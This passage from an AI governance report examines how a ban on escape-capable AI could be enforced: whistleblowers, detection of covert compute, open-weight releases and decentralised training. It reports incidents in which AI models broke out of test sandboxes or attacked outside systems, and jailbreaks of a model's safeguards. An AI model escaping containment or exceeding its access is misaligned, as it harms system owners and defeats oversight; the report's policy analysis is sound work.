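Those odds are probably too optimistic for a state project, which would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Baker's group expects that projects would still need some people to lead them, maintain the data centre and oversee the AI. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering to be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. A covert project could remove that training, but whoever removed it could become a whistleblower.

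Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher proposes anonymous channels and large rewards, modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Funding rewards from penalties would work when the violator is a company, but a foreign government is unlikely to pay a fine. Rewards for reporting a government would have to come from a fund set up by the other members of the agreement.

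Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a government could punish relatives who stayed behind. The offer would matter most to whistleblowers in authoritarian states, who risk far more than their jobs. But it would help only people who could get their families out, and a government could stop key staff from travelling.

Leaders could also encourage reporting. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher thinks world leaders could similarly declare it a serious offence to join a covert AI project, even on a superior's orders. The declaration would give a reluctant official grounds to refuse, though it would not prove that anyone was complying.

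Baker and colleagues would add regular meetings between inspectors and employees, so that a government could not easily stop whistleblowers from talking to inspectors. Employees would also see some of what their employer had told the inspectors and could point out false statements. These arrangements would cover only staff at declared sites, but a covert project would probably recruit from those sites, and the remaining employees might notice who had left.

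Interviews can expose people even if they don't intend to reveal anything, because a group that is lying has to keep its story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would admit to a state secret in front of one of that state's officials.

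Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful. Scher favors funding research into them, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could easily abuse the technology. Polygraphs, the usual lie detectors, are compulsory for all CIA and National Security Agency staff, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Even a fairly good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 30,000 AI researchers secretly work on a banned project, and a test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag 80 guilty researchers and 1,495 innocent ones. Investigators could use the result to decide whom to investigate further, but not as proof.

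Intelligence agencies can investigate a country without its consent. They can look for chip rentals and hiring in financial records, intercept communications and recruit informants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states because an international body with its own spies would create new risks for its members. Under that arrangement, a smaller member might have to trust that the United States was watching China closely and that China was doing the same to the United States.

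Scher expects AI projects to be harder for intelligence agencies to find than past weapons programmes, because only their chips and data centres have much physical presence, and research needs few of them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human informants will become more important as AI spreads disinformation and makes electronic communications less secure. But counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which would make informants harder to recruit.

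Scher suggests that police run undercover operations, posing as a secret AI project to find researchers willing to work for one or chip owners willing to rent to one. A real project would then have trouble recruiting, because candidates couldn't tell whether the offer was a trap. Governments could also use these operations to entrap researchers they disliked, so the operations would need strict court oversight.

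A tip about a secret project is useful only if someone can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice, at any site in any member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher would copy this rule for AI and suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants. Inspectors could then search computers and files as well as buildings, which would help because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. However, no member of the convention has ever demanded such an inspection, and a similar rule for AI may do little if governments consider it too provocative to use.

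### Combining several methods

Detection methods that often fail individually can still work well together. Suppose that satellites miss 50% of covert projects, power records miss 60% and human sources miss 70%. If the methods fail independently, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of projects would escape all three, and at least one method would find the other 79%.

In practice, detection methods are not independent, because a project that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in others. A small site has inconspicuous cooling, a normal electricity bill and few employees. A competent security service would guard against all three methods of detection at once.

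Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful. Satellites miss 10% of the careless ones and 90% of the careful ones. Power records miss 25% and 95%, and human sources miss 42% and 98%. On average, the three methods still miss 50%, 60% and 70% of projects. But all three now miss about 1% of careless projects and 84% of careful ones, so almost every project that stays hidden is a careful one. Overall, 42% of projects stay hidden, twice the 21% expected if the methods failed independently.

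There is also an opposite effect, because hiding a project from one method usually takes extra money, contractors and accomplices, which can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues consider this a major advantage of human sources, because people who help defeat a technical check can also report it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI projects, so any overall detection rate is a guess.

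### Plan A and the last 1.5%

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power could stay hidden comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides could audit.

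*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the scenario's writers, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that would be hard to hide, and investigators would find the others through manufacturers' customer records. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

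Epoch AI's public search found owners for only 78% of chips, but governments could do much better because they can demand sales records and enter buildings. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem for the estimate. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China were a third of its computing power, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and a hidden share of 1.5% would be 30,000. Even if investigators found every legal chip, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones to get the hidden total that low. Honest declarations from China would make this easy, but the plan is supposed to work even if each side tries to cheat.

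The percentage will become easier to achieve as the legal stock grows, because chips smuggled before 2026 will make up less of the total, but the number of hidden chips could still grow. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the group assumes that a Chinese covert project has about 500,000. If that is 1.5% of China's stock, China would have about 33 million in total.

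The next table shows what the hidden chips could do at 40% of their peak speed if they all worked together on one training run. This would be harder if they were spread over many sites.

| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock at the end of 2025 | 30,000 | 23 hours | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million leading chips, if as fast as H100s | 303,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days | 96 days |
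| The covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Even if a search found 98.5% of chips, a secret project could therefore use the remaining 1.5% to exceed any of the proposed caps on training, and would exceed MIRI's in less than a day.

### Would a covert project fall behind?

The AI Futures Project accepts that hidden chips could train powerful AI, but calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Computing power drives much of AI progress, and the covert project would have about one-thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the agreement. It would also have trouble using the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would monitor their use.

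One critic of the plan asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. The answer depends on how much computing power affects research speed. If speed is proportional to computing power, a project with one-thirtieth of the computing power would take 30 times as long. If speed grows with the square root of computing power, it would take only about five and a half times as long. The group's estimate falls between these cases, so it is plausible, but a modest change in the assumed relationship could halve it.

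Nobody outside the leading companies knows which assumption is right. Scher notes that public evidence does not establish how much a lack of computing power holds back AI research, and that studies disagree. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group calls its model a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

A ban can also let a slow covert project catch up with legal developers, even though it fell further behind every year before the ban. Suppose the project starts *g* years behind, measured in years of progress at the old pace. If it works at a fraction *h* of that pace and legal developers work at a fraction *l*, it catches up after *g* / (*h* − *l*) years, as long as *h* is larger than *l*. A project that starts one year behind and works at a tenth of the old pace would catch up in ten years if legal development stopped, and in twenty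 if legal development continued at a twentieth of the old pace. It would never catch up if legal developers worked at a tenth of the old pace or faster.

Plan A deals with this by letting legal AI keep improving under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Legal developers would have hundreds of times more computing power than a covert project, so they should stay ahead for as long as the ceiling keeps rising. But they would have to publish their research, which the covert project could read. The plan is therefore designed to get most of its progress from additional chips, because a rival can't copy a data centre the way it can copy a published method.

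MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would restrict the research itself, so a covert project would have few new methods to copy and would have to make its own discoveries. But legal developers would not be advancing, so even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them. Supporters of Plan A argue that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage while legal AI was improving, but could give a large one after a long halt.

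Plan A would face the same difficulty later, because it would pause legal AI in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The group expects that by 2040 lie detectors and other verification methods will be good enough to show that no covert project exists. The later years of the plan therefore depend partly on lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues would rather nobody developed.

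The argument about speed is fairly convincing for an agreement that aims to stop one country from reaching superintelligence first. It is much weaker for a breakout ban, because a covert project does not need to overtake anyone to build a model that can escape. With 30,000 chips, it could match the computing behind most of the Claude models of 2026 in about three months. Several models from that year broke into real outside systems, though Anthropic has not said how much computing each took. The project would also need good data and methods, and its first attempt might fail, but repeating what others have done is usually easier than doing it for the first time.

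Shorter projects are also less likely to be found. If investigators have an independent 20% chance of finding a project each year, a ten-year project has an 11% chance of staying hidden until it finishes, while a one-year project has an 80% chance. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could therefore be a serious obstacle to a secret attempt at superintelligence but still miss most projects whose only goal is a model that can escape. A covert project could finish even sooner if it started from a model whose weights were already public.

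## What can a ban do once a model's weights are public?

A ban can do little about a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone can download the weights, keep them offline and pass them on, and no authority has a full list of who has them. A government could still forbid people to run the model, but to enforce the rule it would have to find the people running it.

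This problem may already exist. In August 2026 the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The model was already openly available. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) described a dispute over whether the model's guardrails or the test's set-up was to blame. If the testers had left an opening, the case resembles Anthropic's incidents more than OpenAI's, and it doesn't show that K3 can escape sound containment. But even if a regulator proved that K3 could, an order to Moonshot would not affect the copies other people hold.

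### Why publishing is irreversible

Closed models are much easier to withdraw than models with public weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. In *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, Nolan reported that the order cut off every customer worldwide. Customers regained access on 1 July. The government had to deal with only one company because Anthropic kept the weights to itself and customers could only send requests to the models.

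The day after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2, and it published the weights on 16 June. A week later, no single government order could have withdrawn the model. Z.ai could have shut down its own service and deleted its files, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have had it.

Publishing the weights also removes most safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so it can screen requests, watch for misuse and ban users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer loses these options permanently when it releases the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but people who have them can often undo that training easily, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,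 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own work. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

A published model can also become more capable after its release. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July (*CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*). Five weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is built on the same base model but is much better at hacking. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai had its own staff and chips for this, but anyone with an open model's weights can attempt something similar.

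New methods keep making such improvements cheaper. In early 2025 researchers taught an existing model to reason at length using only about a thousand worked examples, which they published. Someone could have used these to give the same skill to Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released the previous July, even though testers would not have found it in the model then. Better software around a model, such as tools that let it work for days without losing track of its task, can also add abilities after release. Tests at release therefore give only a lower bound on what people can later get the model to do.

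### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

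Open models are further behind at hacking, which matters more for escape. AISI put the gap at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't establish that the gap is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against measuring models from different years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

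If a ban had stopped every closed laboratory on 3 December and left open developers alone, the open developers would match the best closed models on the market in about three to seven months at their recent pace, depending on the skill. At half that pace, it would take six to fourteen months. Once they caught up, the ban would no longer keep that level of ability from anyone. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on closed models' answers, so open developers would probably slow down somewhat without new closed models to learn from. Matching the stronger models that laboratories have not released would also take longer.

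The benefit can disappear quickly. 145 days after the US government had Fable 5 switched off, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score than Fable 5 on Raschka's figures.

For a breakout ban, the more important comparison is with the models that got into outside systems in 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which was involved in one of those incidents. The open model did less well in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but a real escape probably looks more like the long attack than the short tasks. A ban on closed laboratories would therefore come too late to keep some of the relevant skills from becoming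 public, though perhaps not the abilities of the strongest models.

### What it takes to run a copy

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The model fits in one server, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. Amazon Ergo, at 1.1 trillion weights, would only just fit. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights according to PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown*, would fit on six chips. Storing each weight in half a byte would let a trillion-weight model fit on four chips, though this usually reduces quality somewhat.

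The eight chips would cost $320,000 at about $40,000 each, which a small company could afford. The server would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four electric ovens. The weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast office internet connection could transfer them in a little over two hours.

Enforcement after release would therefore have to extend to individual servers. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would fill about 2.5 million servers of this size, and inspectors would have to find out which model each one was running. Even MIRI's draft agreement would leave a pair of such servers unmonitored.

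### Rules before publication

Because so little works after a model's weights are public, the most promising rules apply before a developer publishes them. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of release in which a developer may open a model further only after showing that it is safe enough. They observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

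A breakout ban could require a test for the ability to escape. The test would have to be harsher than one for a closed model. Testers should remove the safeguards and train the model further, because people who download the model will do both. Testers could still miss the ability, and that mistake would be permanent.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) reported that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. British and American government testers published the assessment on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release K3's weights. That gave defenders a warning, but neither government had the authority to stop Moonshot, a Beijing company, from releasing the weights.

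The United States doesn't require such tests of its own developers either. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the government's voluntary testing programme leaves out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the programme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and officials may add open ones later if their abilities jump. For a breakout ban, testing open models matters more, because the government can have a closed model withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous.

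A simpler rule would set a threshold above which nobody may publish weights. Legislators could base it on hacking scores, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows that they would need a wide safety margin. Training compute is a steadier measure, since the amount a developer used to train a model doesn't change after release. But as training methods improved, a compute threshold would allow the release of more capable models.

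A more lenient threshold would let developers publish any model no more capable than those already public, since such a model would add little to what people can already do. But one developer outside the law's reach could raise the limit for everyone by publishing a stronger model. In November 2026, for instance, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have allowed American companies to publish models as capable as the best closed models were in early September.

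Staged release gives a model to a few trusted users first and to everyone later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

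Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights when someone downloads them. In tests by Anthropic, a competitor, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

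A two-week delay gives defenders some time to repair their software, but it helps enforce a ban only if somebody can cancel the next stage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their best hacking models. Permanent restrictions let a developer withdraw access later, but they can also fail if trusted users receive the weights themselves. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

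Legislators could also make developers liable for harm that their published models cause. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Andrea Miotti said there was a strong case for liability because it gives developers a reason to prevent accidents. Liability would work best on large companies with much to lose, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $5 billion expects to earn $100 million from publishing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society would be better off if the company kept the weights private. But the company's own expected loss is only $50 million (1% of $5 billion), so it would still expect to profit from publishing.

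Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if any insurer would accept the rest of the risk, because the insurer would charge for it. Courts would also have to decide how much to blame the developer when someone else has altered the model. Liability would have no effect on an anonymous developer, and little on a foreign one with no assets in the country.

Some researchers are trying to make weights that resist modification. One approach is to train the model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail or ruin it. Another is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has fewer dangerous skills to begin with. This second approach suits biology better than it suits escape, because the skills a model needs to get past containment overlap with ordinary programming, which is a large part of what makes these models useful. Somebody with enough data and computing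 power can also teach the model the missing skills later. These methods could make misuse harder, perhaps enough to stop casual users. AISI thinks that several measures in combination could meaningfully reduce the risk of open models, but that no current approach guarantees safety. A legal ban could not yet rely on a developer's promise that its weights are tamper-proof.

### Rules after publication

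Hosting platforms are the most obvious place to intervene once a model is out. Hugging Face holds more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. A law could require such platforms to demand a test certificate before accepting a powerful model, and to remove any model that a regulator bans. This would make a banned model harder for most people to get. It would work much better on the day of release than a month later, because people who already had the file could share it directly or through a platform in another country. When Meta asked websites to remove the leaked LLaMA weights, other copies kept circulating. Platforms would also struggle to judge the many altered versions that users upload.

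Governments could discourage companies from using particular models. As of October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models and was relying on measures such as procurement bans and support for American competitors (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Such rules influence businesses with reputations and government contracts, but they would not affect a hobbyist who gives an unsafe model access to the internet.

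Export controls have a similar limit, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The best remaining chokepoint is hardware. A government that can't recall a model could still limit how many copies run at once by monitoring large clusters of chips and requiring cloud companies to check their customers.

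Limits on large-scale running could contain the consequences of an escape, but would not stop one from happening. A thousand servers of the kind described above would contain 8,000 chips, cost about $320 million and draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites begin to find data centres. Somebody running a very large number of agents would therefore have trouble hiding it. But one capable agent needs very little computing. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an offline test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

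### The case for open weights

Restricting publication has serious drawbacks. Scientists need the weights for some kinds of safety research, including part of AISI's work. Hospitals and other organisations with private data can run an open model on their own machines without sending anything to the developer. Nobody can take that model away from them, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, closed American models refused to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2.

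Open models also reach people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants offline on a farmer's phone.

More than 50 companies defended open weights in a July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, shared by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, they argued that open models give businesses more access to AI, support innovation and make providers compete. The letter followed reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which several signatories used. Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and there is good evidence for the point about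 competition. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost about 60% less per task than Opus 4.6 on the tasks both models always solved.

The letter favoured cheap, specialised open models, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems," and did not ask for every model to be open. Someone could consistently sign it and support a ban on publishing models that can escape. Models for Māori speech recognition and cassava diagnosis would fall below any sensible threshold for a ban. General models such as GLM-5.3 are the hard cases, because the same skills help both defenders and attackers.

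Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued more broadly in July that it seems dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. This is the strongest objection to a ban on open weights. If only a few companies and governments may hold the best models, outsiders can't check how those models behave and need the owners' permission to use them. But open weights spread power less evenly than they seem to, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with eight. A ban that also stopped closed laboratories from building such models would concentrate power less than one that only stopped publication.

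Miotti replied that openness now may lead to less freedom later. If powerful AI spreads to everyone, he argued, the only way to keep the world stable will be much more surveillance, as it would be if every house had a nuclear weapon. He would rather limit a few developers today and leave everyone else's privacy alone. The hardware figures support his comparison, since watching a few dozen leading developers would be far less intrusive than watching 2.5 million servers. However, his argument holds only if published models will become catastrophically dangerous and governments would respond with surveillance. It also gets weaker with each release, because a ban can prevent only the surveillance that future models would require.

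### Resilience as an alternative

Some researchers would put more effort into making society harder to damage. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

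Once a model is public, resilience has a major advantage over a ban because it works without anyone having to find the copies. Secure software protects its users equally well from open, secret and foreign models. Better checks on new software might also have kept Claude Mythos 5's malicious package off outside systems, regardless of the model's capabilities.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. In April Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has similar skills, less than five months later. A ban on closed laboratories alone would remove this head start, because the first model with a new skill might then be an open one, available to attackers and defenders on the same day.

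But many organisations take months to install repairs after a flaw is found. Some harms are also much easier to cause than to prevent. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a released pathogen, which could kill many people while AI was still helping scientists to develop a vaccine. Resilience is more promising against escape, because an escaped model needs computers to run on and can be shut out of well-defended ones. Epoch's Firefox result suggests that software makers would have to get security fixes to users much faster than they do now.

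## Could a banned model be trained on scattered computers?

Most limits on data centres are based on the assumption that training a powerful model takes many chips in one place. Since 2023 researchers have weakened that assumption by training single models on computers in different countries, linked by ordinary internet connections. The best published model trained this way performs about as well as one Meta released in 2023, so the method does not yet threaten a ban. It needs at least as many chips as training in one place, and usually more, but it lets a developer spread them over sites too small for most rules to cover.

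### Why training normally happens in one building

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of the training text and calculates how every weight should change to predict that text better. The chips then average these changes and apply the result, so all the copies are identical again before the next step. The chips may share these changes several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

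Suppose a model has ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, and a site has to send a change for every weight over a 100 Mbit/s line:

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes = 160 gigabits

160 gigabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A modern data centre link, at 400 gigabits a second, does this in 0.4 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds, the site on the slow line would work for ten seconds and then wait 27 minutes. A ten-day run would then take more than four years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home connections in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years.

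### Training apart and averaging

The best-known solution is to exchange changes much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that Google DeepMind developed for linking separate groups of chips:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round, and sends only that difference.
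4. The sites average the differences and use the average to update the shared weights.
5. The updated weights become the starting point for the next round.

For example, suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 1.10, 1.06, 0.98 and 1.02. The average change is +0.04, so every site begins the next round with 1.04. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, because simple averaging worked poorly in the team's tests.

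In the ten-billion-weight example, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds and the exchange takes 1,600, so communication adds about a third to the training time. This assumes the site can send its changes and receive the average at the same time.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight groups of chips and a model of 150 million weights. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing power, and the groups communicated 500 times less. Their largest model had only 400 million weights, so they could not show that the method would work at a useful size.

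Later methods also shrink each message. A site sends only the largest changes, rounds them to a few possible values, and saves the rest for later rounds. The kind of compression used in the largest public run would cut the sending time in the example from 27 minutes to under half a minute.

The main drawback is that the copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, according to Epoch AI. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a run in one data centre. Nobody has published a test with close to that many sites.

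### What the public runs achieved

The largest completed training run on scattered computers that anyone appears to have published is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least 70 participants contributed in total, with up to 20 in any one round. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The sites trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so the chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

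The table compares it with two earlier public runs and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The computing figures for Consilience and Llama 2 assume the usual six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Where it trained | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
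| Consilience (first run) | Nous Research | 40 billion | Approved participants, over the internet | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites at once | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | Meta's own data centres | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on this exam, which shows that 20 sites on ordinary internet connections can produce a competent model. Neither of the two earlier runs had done so. Covenant-72B took a little over half as much computing power as Llama 2, but Covenant AI had newer data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show that scattered training is more efficient. Llama 2 was also already old by 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

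Several other projects that people describe as decentralised did something different:

- Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 is larger and newer than INTELLECT-1, but the company trained it in a centralised setting.
- INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to give further training to an existing 32-billion-weight model, and did not train a new one from scratch.
- Teutonic-I, a ten-billion-weight model from August 2026, came out of a competition. Contributors separately tried to improve the best version so far, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* counts 203 successful attempts in 70 days.
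- Marin, a model with 535 billion weights that began training in September, is open in another sense. Its developers publish their code and training logs, but a foundation gave them the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

Trade sites have reported bigger plans. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described how the people who took over the network behind Covenant-72B hoped to train a trillion-parameter model. Teutonic-I, which the same network produced four months later, is a hundredth of that size. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reported a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines, but showing that training can run is far short of producing a finished model.

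### How far these runs are from the proposed limits

Covenant-72B used about half the computing power at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin, and about one two-thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP cap in *A Narrow Path*. Scattered training is therefore close to exceeding only the strictest of these thresholds.

Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At that rate, starting from Covenant-72B, public runs would pass 10^24 FLOP by summer 2026, 10^25 in spring 2027 and 10^27 in autumn 2028. Summer 2026 has passed without a public run of that size, which suggests that growth has slowed.

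The main limit is how many chips a network can attract. Epoch AI compared AI networks with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, Folding@home had enough raw computing power for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though many of its computers would have been poorly suited to AI. A higher estimate comes from the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. AI hardware of that value could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

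The Bitcoin comparison overstates how much hardware a banned project could attract. People buy Bitcoin equipment because they expect to profit legally from it, and few would invest billions in hardware that a court could seize. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) calculated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised only about $145 million by mid-2025. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will catch up with the leading companies this decade.

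A developer deliberately evading the rules could go further than the public projects have. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a well-funded developer that kept every site below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimated that this developer could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years using $1.6 million of hardware. Passing 10^25 would take $31 million, and 10^26 would take $3.8 billion and thousands of sites.

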